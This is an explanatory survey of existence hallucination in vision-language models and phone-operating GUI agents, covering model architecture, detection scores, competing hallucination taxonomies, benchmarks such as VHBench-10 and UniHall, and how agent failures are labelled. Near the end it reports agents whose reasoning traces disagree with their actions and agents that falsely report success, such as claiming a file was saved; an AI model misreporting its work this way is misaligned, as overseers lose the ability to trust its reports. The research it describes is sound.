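# Element existence hallucination: when vision-language models find objects and buttons that are not there

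## How models look at images and operate screens

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Existence hallucination is an error in which a VLM reports, locates or acts on something that is absent from its input image. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which a VLM operating a device had to return to the previous screen. It tried to click a back arrow in the bottom-left corner, but the screen had no back arrow.

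The missing thing, or *element*, can be an object in a photograph or a button, icon or text field on a screen. An *observation* is the photograph or screenshot that the model works from at a given moment.

### From image to answer

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes what the patch looks like. A projector, usually a small neural network, converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image and the question together and produces the answer. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also lists designs without a separate encoder, such as Fuyu-8B, which feeds raw patches through a single linear projection.

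Qwen2.5-VL, the model that clicked the missing arrow, follows the three-part plan. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), its encoder takes a patch every 14 pixels, and its projector merges every four neighbouring patches into one vector. Each vector therefore covers about 28 by 28 pixels. A screenshot of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels gives 6,400 patches, which merge into 1,600 vectors, and a small icon may occupy only one or two of them. The vectors then enter the language model's context in the same way as word vectors, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains.

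The language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. If I is the image, Q the question and y₁, y₂, … the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(answer | I, Q) = P(y₁ | I, Q) × P(y₂ | I, Q, y₁) × P(y₃ | I, Q, y₁, y₂) × …

At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. These probabilities depend on the image, the wording of the question, the text so far and the semantic prior, meaning what context and training make likely before the particular image is taken into account. No separate step compares the chosen word with the image, so a model can write "bench" about a photograph without one if the other factors all favour the word.

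Developers usually start with a language model already trained on text alone. They then train only the projector, on captioned images, while keeping the encoder and the language model fixed. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), this first stage used about 67 billion tokens for Qwen3-VL, the successor of Qwen2.5-VL, and the next stage trained all three parts together on about a trillion.

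### Locations written as text

A VLM can also answer with a location in the image, which it usually writes as tokens. In *Pix2seq*, Chen, Saxena and colleagues (2021) showed that this works by dividing an image's height and width into numbered bins and training a network to write five tokens per object: four bin numbers for two opposite corners of a rectangle around the object, and one token for the kind of object.

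Current models differ mainly in how they write coordinates. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (Jiang, Huo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three variants. Some models have a dedicated token for each relative position from 0 to 999, some spell out the same positions with ordinary tokens, and some write pixel values digit by digit, so that 1921 becomes 1, 9, 2, 1. The paper's own model, Rex-Omni, uses dedicated tokens and needs four of them for a rectangle, while the spelled-out form needs fifteen. In a minority of systems, the language model instead picks from a list of candidate regions or passes a signal to a separate module that computes the coordinates.

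A model that writes coordinates as tokens can give a location for anything it can name, and the four numbers for a box over empty background are as well-formed as those for a box over a button. In Rex-Omni's format, the model writes "None" instead of coordinates if the image lacks the requested object. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention. But the model still has to generate "None" rather than one of a thousand coordinate tokens, and whether it does depends on training.

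Chen and colleagues had a related problem. Their network tended to produce the token that ends the list before it had listed every object. When they lowered that token's probability to get longer lists, the additions were often noisy or duplicate rectangles. They reduced the problem by adding random false objects to the training sequences and teaching the network to label them as noise.

### Detection and its scores

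Object detection is the task of finding every instance of certain categories in an image, for example every chair, and drawing a bounding box around each. A bounding box is an upright rectangle that encloses the object. To decide whether a predicted box is right, evaluators compare it with a box that a human annotator drew, using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes share ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

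Under the usual rule, which Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) give in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, a prediction is a true positive if its IoU with a real object's box exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5, and a false positive otherwise. If the predicted and real boxes are both 100 by 100 pixels and one is shifted 20 pixels sideways, they share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67 and the prediction is a true positive. With a shift of 40 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.43 and the prediction becomes a false positive.

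Precision and recall summarise the result for a whole image or dataset. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that some predicted box matches. Suppose a photograph shows 8 chairs and a model draws 10 boxes, of which 6 match. Precision is 6/10, or 60%, and recall is 6/8, or 75%. The F1 score, their harmonic mean, is 67%.

Existence hallucinations lower precision, but so do other errors. Of the four unmatched boxes in the example, one might surround a real chair too loosely, another might repeat a chair that already has a box, another might contain a stool, and the last might mark bare floor. All four lower precision equally, but only the last is an existence hallucination, so a precision of 60% does not mean that 40% of the boxes are hallucinated.

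Conventional detectors attach a confidence score to each box, which *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) defines as the probability that the box contains an object. The user sets a confidence threshold and discards every box below it. If a stricter threshold removes three unmatched boxes and one matching box from the example, five of the remaining six boxes are correct, so precision rises to 83% and recall drops to 62.5%. Researchers often vary the threshold over its whole range and report average precision, the area under the resulting curve of precision against recall.

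Jiang and colleagues note that VLMs often lack reliable confidence scores. Without these scores, a user cannot simply raise a score cutoff to remove doubtful boxes, so Jiang and colleagues compare models by precision, recall and F1. On COCO, a standard collection of photographs with 80 object categories, Rex-Omni reached a precision of 76.3% and a recall of 68.1% at the 0.5 threshold. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL had nearly the same precision, 75.8%, but a recall of only 55.4%.

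We can learn little from these figures about how models handle absent objects, because Jiang and colleagues asked the VLMs only for categories that the photograph contained. For detectors with a fixed list of categories, they kept only the boxes whose category was present. None of the false positives is therefore an answer to a request for something absent. The comparison would not penalize a model for drawing a box in response to every request, whatever the picture showed.

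### Grounding and the agent's step

Grounding means turning a description of an element into its coordinates in the image. For screens, *GoClick* (Li, Chen and Zhang, 2026) defines it as a function c = g(I, L), where I is a screenshot, L is a description such as "the blue submit button" or "the login field", and c is either a bounding box or the element's centre point. A point normally counts as correct if it falls inside the element's true box.

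The best models now do very well by this measure. Yu and colleagues measured 93.2% for GPT-6 Astra on ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of high-resolution screenshots of professional software, and 97.9% on the easier ScreenSpot-V2. However, the function g returns coordinates for every pair of screenshot and description, so it has no output for a description that matches nothing on the screen. The scoring rule can't cover such descriptions either, because it tests the point against a target box.

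A GUI agent is a model that operates a graphical user interface by reading screenshots and then clicking, typing or taking other actions. In *MMBench-GUI*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) divide such agents into two designs. In a modular agent, a general VLM plans what to do and describes the element it needs to a separate grounding model, which locates that element on the screen. A native agent does both the planning and the locating in one model. Many agents work from the screenshot alone, but some also receive the page's HTML code or its accessibility tree, a list of interface elements that software keeps for tools such as screen readers. The accessibility tree could help show whether a button exists, but its form varies between platforms and it is prone to noise.

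Jin and colleagues describe an agent's work as a series of steps. At each step, the agent receives the current screenshot, the user's instruction and the history of earlier steps. It produces a reasoning trace, which is text about what is on the screen and what to do next, and an action. In their illustration, an agent looking for the best price on a used item writes down the price on the page, $209.00, and the condition. It compares them with what it found earlier in another shop, concludes that this is the better deal, and clicks "Add to Cart". The device carries out the click, and a new screenshot begins the next step.

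The set of actions is small. The one that Jin and colleagues use is typical:

- click or long-press at a point, given by its coordinates
- type a text
- scroll up, down, left or right
- open an app by name, go to the home screen or show recent apps
- go back one screen with a system command
- wait for the screen to load
- declare the task complete, or declare it incomplete and give a reason

Only clicking and long-pressing require coordinates. The system's back command works whether or not the screen shows a back arrow. An agent that cannot find what it needs can scroll or end the task by declaring it impossible. A click on an empty spot is still a valid command, and neither the action format nor the device necessarily rejects it.

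### Why absence is harder than location

A model can confirm that a screen has a back arrow by finding one, but to confirm that there is none, it has to rule out every place where an arrow could be. In the screenshot of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels, one or two of the 1,600 vectors may be enough to confirm that an arrow is present, while confirming that it is absent depends on all of them. Small or faint icons make this harder, because a model that doesn't report one may simply have overlooked it.

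The same asymmetry appears in how people label data and score detectors. Detection has no natural count of true negatives, the cases where a model correctly leaves something out, because an image contains an arbitrary number of "non-objects" (*The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*, 2021). The field therefore relies on precision and recall, which don't use true negatives. A missing label also doesn't prove that an object is absent. The photograph collection Open Images has separate labels for present and absent categories, but the labelling is not exhaustive, so a category with neither label may or may not be in the picture.

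Yu and colleagues faced the problem when they used several models to label training images automatically. Their system accepts an ordinary answer once every required fact about it has passed a check. If the query asks for all instances, the system must also confirm that the search covered everything the query asked about. An empty answer would pass a check of its boxes by default, since it has none that could fail. They therefore treat absence as a fact that needs evidence and require a complete search for every empty answer, even where a positive answer to the same query would not need one. A missing output or a failed labelling run does not count as evidence of absence.

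An agent's screenshot shows only part of the app, so a button missing from it may be further down the page or behind a menu. Even a thorough search of the screenshot shows only that the button is not visible now. That may be a reason to scroll, but it is not yet a reason to declare the task impossible.

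## How hallucinated objects in images are classified

Bai and colleagues' survey of hallucination sets out a widely used scheme that sorts errors in image descriptions into category, attribute and relation. A model can make the last two kinds of error without inventing an object. It may give a real chair the wrong colour (an attribute error) or put a real cup on the wrong side of a plate (a relation error).

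Imagine a photograph of a kitchen. A grey cat sleeps on a wooden chair, and two white cups stand on the table beside it. A dark coat hangs over a second chair, a mirror on the wall reflects the cat, and the front wheel of a car shows through the open door. A model could make each of the three errors about this picture:

- **Category:** the model names a kind of object that the image lacks, or assigns an object to the wrong kind. "A bowl of fruit stands on the table."
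- **Attribute:** the kind is right, but a property such as colour, shape, material, number or action is wrong. "The cat on the chair is black."
- **Relation:** the objects and their properties are right, but the connection between them is wrong. "The cat is sleeping under the chair."

Bai and colleagues exclude objects that a model fails to mention, partly because human judges in an earlier captioning competition cared more about correctness than detail.

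Under these definitions, an attribute error counts only if the category is right, and a relation error counts only if the category and attributes are both right. Applied strictly, they make "a black dog is sleeping under the chair" a single category error, although the animal, its colour and its position are all wrong. *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset that marks individual hallucinated words in a text, has a similar rule. If a model mentions a white shelf in a room without shelves, only "shelf" counts as an object hallucination, and the colour does not count as another error.

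### Two errors in one class

The category class covers both "a bowl of fruit stands on the table" and "a dog is sleeping on the chair". Nothing in the kitchen corresponds to the bowl, but there is an animal on the chair, which the model has misnamed. If asked for bounding boxes, the model could draw an accurate box around the animal it called a dog, but any box for the bowl would be wrong.

Bai and colleagues' only examples of category hallucination are benches, a fence and some clouds that a model described but that were not in the image. Later papers define the term differently. *Semantic Similarity is a Spurious Measure of Comic Understanding* (Driggers-Ellis, Tibrewal and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the detection of objects that are not present, while *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an error in classifying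 objects. *HalLoc* includes both meanings in one entry, which defines an object hallucination as "a non-existent object" and then refers to "the misidentified object".

The two errors are easy to treat as one because they look the same when a caption is compared with a list of the categories in the picture. The kitchen's list would contain cat, chair, cup, table, coat, mirror and car, but not "bowl" or "dog". This comparison also misses some errors. If a real dog lay on the floor, a model could call the cat a dog and still use only words from the list. It could also add a third cup, because "cup" is already on the list.

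*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors by whether the thing the answer refers to exists in the image. The error is an "invention" if the thing does not exist there, and a "mischaracterization" if it does but the answer misidentifies or misdescribes it. Three annotators applied this rule to each of 20,000 answers to questions about images. Most of the answers came from five VLMs, and 1,600 were based on errors that people had written on purpose.

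Their examples show that the rule doesn't settle every case. Mentioning a "red bus" when no bus is visible is an invention, and calling a van a "bus" is a mischaracterization. If a model writes "a red bus" about a street with a van and no bus, both examples fit, and the annotator has to guess whether "bus" refers to the van.

Annotators often disagreed. Mickus and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Where all annotators found a hallucination, their agreement on its type was 0.43 for randomly chosen model answers and 0.63 for the human-written ones. Each writer had set out to make one kind of error, but annotators still confused inventions with mischaracterizations.

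One published answer describes a black sheep as grazing with its head lowered. All three annotators labelled this an invention, while a model that had labelled the answers beforehand chose mischaracterization. The guidelines support both labels, since they list "imagined actions" under invention and a wrong activity, such as sitting instead of standing, under mischaracterization.

### Hard cases

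A model that calls the cat a dog has clearly misnamed it, because there is one animal on the chair and the model gives it one wrong name. Errors involving the coat are harder to classify. If a model writes "a person is sitting on the second chair", it has probably mistaken the coat for a person, which is also a misnaming. If the same answer also mentions a coat on that chair, the coat already has its correct name, so the person is an addition. In either case, a blind user who relies on the description will believe that someone else is in the room, so a misnaming can be as harmful as an addition, even though it sounds milder.

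If an image shows two cups, Bai and colleagues would treat "there are three cups on the table" as an attribute error, because they place counting under attributes. This is a little odd, since a count is not a property of any one cup. Mickus and colleagues have a separate class for miscounting, but "a third cup stands on the windowsill" fits their definition of an invention, because it describes a particular cup that does not exist. If an element is an individual object rather than a kind of object, both sentences are existence hallucinations. "There is one cup" is not, because it leaves a cup out, so a class for counting errors mixes inventions with omissions.

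None of these definitions mentions reflections. In a photograph of a kitchen with one cat and its reflection in a mirror, two parts of the image look like a cat. The statement "there are two cats in the kitchen" is false, but "the mirror shows a cat" is true. A box around the reflection labelled "cat" could count as right or wrong, depending on whether the annotators were labelling what the picture shows or what the room contains. If the real cat were outside the frame, its reflection would be good evidence that there is a cat in the room.

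The schemes disagree more sharply about the car outside the door. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced VHBench-10, a benchmark of ten hallucination types. One type, "occlusion", means judging a whole object from partial evidence, such as inferring a complete car from visible parts of its tyres. Mickus and colleagues accept plausible inferences. Their annotators should accept "a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower stands in the background, but mark "a beach in Thailand" if the beach could be anywhere. By that standard, a wheel in its wheel arch would probably be enough for "a car is parked outside". This rule seems better, because photographs often cut off or hide parts of objects, and a model that never inferred the rest would be of little use. The inference becomes a hallucination when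 the visible part is not enough evidence for the whole object, as with a loose tyre against a wall.

### Where other schemes draw the line

*A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) also has three classes, but they are named existence, attribute and relationship. It defines an existence hallucination as a false claim that certain objects are in the image, and has no separate class for misnaming an object. "A dog is sleeping on the chair" claims that a dog exists, so it presumably belongs under "existence", in which case that class covers nearly the same mixture of errors as "category".

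Chen and colleagues replaced the older classes because those classes could not capture errors about the whole scene, such as calling a kitchen an office. They divide hallucinations into object, attribute and scene levels. The object level covers an object's type, number and location, and their example is a model that describes apples as peaches. This level therefore includes counting errors, which the older classes treated as attribute errors. Errors about relations between objects belong to the scene level.

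VHBench-10 groups its ten types by the visual task that has presumably failed:

- Detection covers absent categories, counting and occlusion.
- Segmentation covers misread text and wrong shapes.
- Localization covers absolute and relative position.
- Classification covers colour, action and interaction.

An example of an absent category is a surfer reported in a picture that shows only beach and sea. Misnamed objects have no agreed category. Wang and colleagues mention misclassified objects as a possible classification error, but none of their three classification types covers them.

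*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates nonexistent objects from misnamed ones most clearly. Fuzzing means automatically altering test inputs to provoke errors. The paper's benchmark, UniHall, treats existence as its own class and lists "category" as an attribute, with the example of a cat called a dog. "Category" therefore covers only misnamed objects in UniHall, whereas in VHBench-10 it covers only absent ones, at least by definition.

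| Scheme | Fruit bowl that is not there | Cat called a dog | Third cup where there are two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | category | category | attribute |
| Yin and colleagues | existence | existence, by its wording | not specified |
| Chen and colleagues | object level | object level | object level |
| Wang and colleagues | detection (category) | no clear place | detection (counting) |
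| Zhou and colleagues | existence | attribute (category) | attribute (number) |
| Mickus and colleagues | invention | mischaracterization | miscounting |

Even a scheme with a separate existence class can put some invented findings in other classes. Zhou and colleagues give three examples in which a model reports a medical finding that is not there, and they class each one differently. They class "there is inflammation in the image", said of a normal medical image, as existence hallucination. They class "there is acute bleeding", said of a normal CT scan, as a wrong state, which is a type of attribute error. If a user asks whether the cancer in a scan is very serious, and the model answers "yes, very serious" although there is no cancer, they class the error as sycophancy, under failures to handle instructions.

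### How VHBench-10 tests for absent objects

Wang and colleagues started with 2,000 images, each with a detailed caption that they treated as true. They asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, to rewrite each caption with one type of hallucination at a time, using a separate instruction for each of the ten types. The model was to do this only if the caption contained something suitable to change. This produced about 10,000 samples, each with an image I, a true caption R and a false caption H.

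The model under test does not write a description. It receives the image and the request "Describe the image", followed by one of the captions, and the researchers calculate how probable the model finds that caption. They use perplexity, which for a caption of n tokens is

PPL = P(caption | I, Q)^(−1/n)

Here P is the product of the model's token probabilities, and Q is the request. A lower perplexity means a more probable caption, and the exponent keeps long captions from looking improbable just because they are long. The model makes an error if PPL(R) > PPL(H), meaning that the false caption H has a lower perplexity than the true caption R. Random guessing would be wrong half the time.

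With its original vision encoder, the open model LLaVA-1.5 was wrong on 2.0% of the category samples, 7.3% of the counting samples and 10.3% of the relative-position samples. Wang and colleagues used the test mainly to compare vision encoders. It works well for this because every version of the model judges the same pairs of captions and no one has to interpret free text.

The test is much weaker as a measure of existence hallucination. An error rate of 2.0% shows only that the model rarely prefers one particular false caption to a true one. The model could still invent objects in more than 2.0% of its own descriptions, because it can add an object that the false caption never mentions, and a long description gives it many opportunities.

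A correct choice also does not prove that the model used the image. The model might assign a lower probability to a surfer than to an empty beach from the wording alone. Recalculating both perplexities without the image would test this, but Wang and colleagues describe no such control.

Differences in wording can affect perplexity more than the false object does. Suppose two captions of 100 tokens differ in one word, and the model assigns the true word a hundred times the probability of the false one. The perplexities then differ by less than 5%. If seven other words in the false caption were each twice as probable as their counterparts in the true one, the false caption would have the lower perplexity. The published samples differ in phrasing. One original describes a slice of bread with dark chocolate spread and banana, in sentences such as "there is a carton of Silk". The false versions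 are more compact and arrange the sentences differently.

The types also overlap in those samples. The "category" version of the breakfast picture replaces the chocolate spread and banana with strawberry jam and strawberries, which looks more like misnaming the food on the bread than adding something to an empty place. The "colour" version turns the dark chocolate white and the plate black, but it also turns the banana into kiwi, so a model may reject this caption because of the fruit and not the colour.

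GPT-4o-mini worked from the caption, not the image, so an object it added might really be in the picture but missing from the caption. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model introduces some error, and estimate that about 20% of realistic cases are hard to fit into their ten types.

### When two rates can be compared

Which mistakes count toward a published rate depends on the classification scheme. In an extreme case, Driggers-Ellis and colleagues asked VLMs to describe comic book pages, checked 31 pages per model by hand, and then translated their error types into older taxonomies. In the scheme of Bai and colleagues, invented quotations became category errors, while wrong descriptions of objects, scenery or characters became "attribute/category" errors. A Qwen2.5 model invented no quotations, but it described objects or scenery wrongly on 11 pages and characters wrongly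 on 14. Because the combined label doesn't separate attribute errors from category errors, the number of pages with a category error could be anything from 0 to 25.

Counting misnamed objects as existence hallucinations would have a smaller effect on a comparison between models in UniHall. In the standard test, without fuzzing, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL had an existence hallucination rate of 9.5%, against 14.0% for GPT-5. Qwen2.5-VL did worse on attributes, with a rate of 27.8% against 21.1%. Zhou and colleagues' main results combine all six kinds of attribute error, so they don't give a separate rate for misnaming. If 100 questions tested misnaming, and each model had the same error rate on them as on attributes overall, adding them to the 200 existence questions would give Qwen2.5-VL a rate of 15.6% and GPT-5 one of 16.4%. This would reduce Qwen2.5-VL's lead from 4.5 percentage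 points to 0.8.

Two tests meant to measure absent objects can also give very different results. LLaVA-1.5 had a rate of 2.0% on VHBench-10, while five models from the next LLaVA generation had existence rates of 21.5% to 24.0% on UniHall. The newer models are unlikely to be ten times worse. UniHall scores models' answers to questions, many of them chosen or edited to be difficult, while VHBench-10 compares the probabilities of two finished captions.

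*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the field has widened from studying objects that are absent from the image to counting, in some benchmarks, any inaccuracy. Its experiments focus on objects in captions because these have the clearest correct answers. Even there, rates per object, per caption and per question have different denominators. If a model writes 100 captions that mention ten objects each, with one invented object in each of 30 captions, then 30% of the captions contain a hallucination but only 3% of the mentioned objects are hallucinated.

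## What counts as an invented interface element

A model that captions a photograph can only describe it wrongly, but a GUI agent can also ignore its instructions, contradict its own plan or miss the button it was aiming at. To separate such errors, Jin and colleagues collected failures of three agent models, Qwen2.5-VL, UI-TARS and GUI-Owl, on recorded phone tasks and grouped similar cases into eight types.

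Four of them are errors of perception:

- Screenshot state: the agent misjudges the condition of the whole screen, for example by starting to work while the page is still loading.
- Element existence: the agent perceives an element that is not there.
- Element attribute: the agent misreads what a real element looks like, what it does or how to operate it, for example by clicking where a long press is necessary.
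- Element relation: the agent misjudges where an element is or how it relates to other elements.

The other four are errors of reasoning:

- Instruction: the agent ignores a specific instruction for the current step.
- Context: the agent's reasoning contradicts its list of allowed actions or its earlier steps, or its action contradicts its reasoning.
- Logic: a conclusion in the reasoning does not follow from what comes before it.
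- Fact: the agent makes something up because it lacks outside knowledge. One agent that had to check the weather in Paris settled on Parinacota, a hamlet in Chile.

A ninth label, "no fatal hallucination", covers correct steps, including those that differ from the recorded solution but work equally well. A step can have up to three labels, either because it contains several errors or because one error fits several types.

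### Element existence

In this taxonomy, an existence error is an element that the agent mentions in its reasoning trace but that is not in the screenshot. The standard example is the missing back arrow. Jin and colleagues attribute it to semantic priors, meaning that the agent assumed a back button was there and disregarded the screenshot. This is plausible, since many Android phones show a back button in the bottom-left corner, but they base the explanation on their reading of the case and not on an experiment that changes what the agent expects.

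Jin and colleagues equate their existence type with the "category" class in the survey by Bai and colleagues, but "category" also covers misnamed objects. If an agent mistakes a house-shaped home icon for a back button, Jin and colleagues call this an attribute error, because the icon exists and the agent is wrong about its function. Their existence type is therefore narrower than "category" and closer to what Mickus and colleagues call an invention.

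### A definition based on action values

Jin and colleagues also give a formal definition of a hallucinated action, which applies to all eight types. Let s be everything the agent has to go on: the instruction, the current screenshot and the history of earlier steps. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent chooses action a. The value Q(s, a) is the return to expect if the agent takes action a now and from then on acts as well as anyone could with the same kind of information. The best action, a*, is the one with the highest value. An action a is "δ-hallucinated" if

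π(a | s) > π(a* | s) and Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a) > δ

In words, the agent prefers a to the best action, and a is worse by more than a tolerance δ.

Suppose a completed task earns 1 and a failed task earns 0, so an action's value is the chance of completing the task. An agent gives a click in the empty corner a probability of 0.6 and the system's back command a probability of 0.3. The click has a value of 0.2, the back command has a value of 0.9, and the tolerance δ is 0.1. The click is δ-hallucinated because the agent prefers it even though its value is 0.7 lower. If the click had a value of 0.85, the difference of 0.05 would be within the tolerance. If the probabilities were swapped, the agent might still click sometimes, because agents often choose at random according to these probabilities. That click would not count, since the agent preferred the better action.

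Nobody can calculate these values for a real phone with real apps, so Jin and colleagues replace the best possible agent with human experts who see only what the agent saw. In practice, each label is an expert's judgement about one step, and the experts follow a written protocol to keep their judgements consistent.

### Why hidden page code does not count

A dataset's recorded solutions can depend on information the agent never had, such as the page's code or how the task later went. Jin and colleagues do not judge an agent against this information. One of their examples of a hidden influence is a browser cookie, a small file where a website stores data about the user.

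Two pages can look identical but behave differently because of a cookie. Suppose "Continue" works on one, but the session has expired on the other and the user has to log in again. If both pages are equally likely and there is only one attempt, a program that reads the cookie always succeeds. An agent that sees only the screen can do no better than a 50% chance of success, which it gets by either clicking "Continue" or logging in again. Neither action is a hallucination, even when it turns out to be wrong.

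An element counts as existing only if it appears in the screenshot. A button in a closed menu may be in the page's code but not in the screenshot, so an agent that describes it as visible has invented it. Conversely, a picture in an advertisement may look exactly like a button. The code would show that it is only a picture, but an agent that works from screenshots can't tell.

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) let the test designer decide what counts as invented. The designer specifies a reference world, which determines what is true, and a view, which determines how much of that world the model receives. A model hallucinates if its output contains a claim that is false in the reference world. In their web example, the user tells an agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The agent receives the page's code, which contains two buttons,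 "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", but tries to click a button with the identifier "submit-btn", which does not exist.

Here the agent can see the whole reference world, so this would also be an error under Jin and colleagues' rule. The two approaches could differ if the agent saw only a screenshot but the test designer still used the code as the reference world. A claim that the screenshot fully supports could then count as a hallucination.

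Even with the code in view, only the identifier is certainly invented. Liu and colleagues also count "There's a Submit button available" as false, but "Confirm Payment" presumably submits the form, and most people would click it if told to submit. If the agent had worked from a picture and clicked that button, calling it "Submit" would have been a harmless difference in wording.

### Hard cases in the labelling protocol

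The case of the missing back arrow is different if the arrow exists. In one recorded step, the agent is told to go back to the previous screen, which it can do with either the arrow or the system command. If the recorded solution uses one and the agent uses the other, a program that compares the two actions reports an error. Jin and colleagues label the step correct if the system command is one of the agent's allowed actions.

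However, if the instruction is "Click on the back button on the screen", the system command violates it, and the step is an instruction error, because this wording tells the agent how to go back and the looser instruction does not. Jin and colleagues give a different reason, which is that an agent cannot tell from the screen alone that the two actions have the same effect. That is a fair point, since an app's own arrow and the system command sometimes lead to different screens, but it applies equally to the looser instruction, where they accept both actions.

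A click on empty space can also be a relation error, in which the agent is right that an element exists but wrong about its position. In another case, the agent meant to click a real icon with three dots and hit a blank area instead. The device receives the same kind of useless click as in the case of the missing arrow, and only the reasoning trace shows the difference.

If the misplaced click lands on something else, the trace may not show which kind of error the agent made. One agent tried to click the "Layers" button of a map app but clicked an unrelated part of the map. Its trace named the button but did not describe it, so Jin and colleagues allow the error to be labeled as attribute, relation or context. In a similar case, the trace also described the button's shape correctly. There they rule out an attribute error, because the agent was evidently aiming for the right icon.

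Jin and colleagues classify overlooking a real button as an attribute error. They argue that the agent knows what it is looking for and comes across the right element, but fails to recognise it because it misreads the element's properties. By contrast, they think an agent that invents a button ignores the screenshot altogether.

This account of what happens inside the model may be right in some cases, but a trace cannot establish it. If an agent never mentions a small icon, its image encoder may have lost the icon, leaving nothing to misread. And if the agent writes "this screen has no back button" when there is one, it makes a false claim about existence, whatever the cause. A better reason to distinguish inventing elements from overlooking them is that reducing one error can increase the other. For example, an agent that never reported any buttons would not invent any, but it would miss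 every button on the screen.

The CAPTCHA case can be read as an error about an interface or about a photograph. A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep out automated programs, and this one asked for all tiles that showed cars. The agent selected a tile without a car. If the whole CAPTCHA image is one interface element, the agent misread its attributes. If the image is an ordinary photograph, the agent reported an absent object, as in the older research on object hallucination. Jin and colleagues discuss the case under existence but acknowledge both readings. The photograph reading seems more natural, because the test asks about objects in the picture. But the agent may have seen something else in the tile and misnamed it as a car.

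Finally, an agent may invent something and then correct itself. It might mention a back arrow, notice that the corner is empty and use the system command instead. The protocol labels this step "no fatal hallucination", the same label it gives any slip in the trace too minor to affect the decision. Its hallucination rate therefore excludes inventions that had no consequences, whereas caption benchmarks usually count every invented object.

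### When the reasoning trace is unreliable or missing

Labelling clicks by their traces makes sense if the trace describes what led to the click. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, tested how often trace and action disagree in phone agents. A separate model read each trace, along with the screenshot and any history, and predicted the action the trace implied. They compared both this implied action and the agent's actual action with the recorded correct one. They call it an execution gap when the trace implies the correct action but the agent does something else, and a reasoning gap when the agent's action is correct but the trace implies a different one.

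Execution gaps were more common than reasoning gaps in 14 of 18 model-dataset combinations. Even the largest UI-TARS models, with 72 billion parameters, had execution gaps in more than 10% of steps on AndroidControl, a collection of recorded Android tasks.

Many of these gaps would barely affect the existence label. If an agent names the right icon but clicks just beside it, the trace implies the correct action and the click fails, which is an ordinary relation error. Reasoning gaps are more troubling, and on one dataset, AITZ, they outnumbered execution gaps for two kinds of agent, AgentCPM and UI-TARS. Dong and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts the agents had learned, which led them to take the action that usually fits a screen regardless of what they had written. Such an agent might click an empty corner because back buttons are usually there, while its trace mentions a real icon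 elsewhere. An annotator would record a relation error, even though the agent had acted as if a missing button existed.

Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, found similar disagreement between plan and action in an agent built on the newer Qwen3.5-9B. In one example, the agent planned to tap a visible plus button but then issued a command to open an app. After ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns rewards for correct actions, its action matched its plan in 83.71% of the AndroidControl steps that rules could judge. Their training method, which leaves correct plans alone and corrects only the action, raised agreement to 89.74%.

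A simpler variant corrected wrong actions without checking whether the plan was right. It raised the agent's accuracy at locating elements on phone screens from 91.82% to 96.01%, but agreement between plan and action fell to 80.04%, which made the agent's trace a less reliable guide to its clicks.

High agreement would not solve the whole problem, because an agent that invents an arrow and then clicks it is still consistent. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) requires a faithful step to be consistent and also to rest on evidence from the interface. Clicking the invented arrow fails the evidence requirement. If key evidence is missing or conflicting, the agent should abstain.

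Some models write no trace, but in a few systems it is still possible to show that the target was absent. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 335 confirmed failures in 40 open-source agent programs. One program, AppAgent, refers to the elements on a phone screen by number. It issued a command to tap element 70 when it had detected only 66, and the command crashed with an error.

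This check is reliable but narrow. It would miss a model that invents a back button and taps number 12, which belongs to another element. It can also wrongly suggest that a real button was invented if the program's detector overlooked it.

Shao and colleagues call the class "observation hallucination" and found it in 13 of the 40 programs. The class also includes false reports of success, such as an agent reporting that it had saved a file when it had not, so these figures don't count only invented elements. Shao and colleagues blame the surrounding software for not checking that the target existed before passing on the command. Such a check would stop the tap on element 70 regardless of why the model chose it.

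With a grounding model, there may be no reasoning trace or numbered list to show whether a click on blank space was a missed attempt at a real button or an attempt at an imagined one. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by asking for an element they know is absent. Any coordinates the model returns are then an existence hallucination, and nobody has to interpret its reasoning.

### False claims and lost value

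The formal definition measures how much worse an action is than the alternative, but an existence hallucination is a false claim about the screen. The earlier example assumed that clicking the empty corner lowers the chance of success to 0.2. A click on a blank area usually does nothing, though, and an action's value assumes that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent could use the system's back command on the next step and lose only a few seconds. Unless the agent was running out of steps, the click might have a value of 0.89, compared with 0.9 for the back command. With a tolerance of 0.1, the click would not count as hallucinated. Jin and colleagues' standard example of an existence error may therefore not meet their own formal definition.

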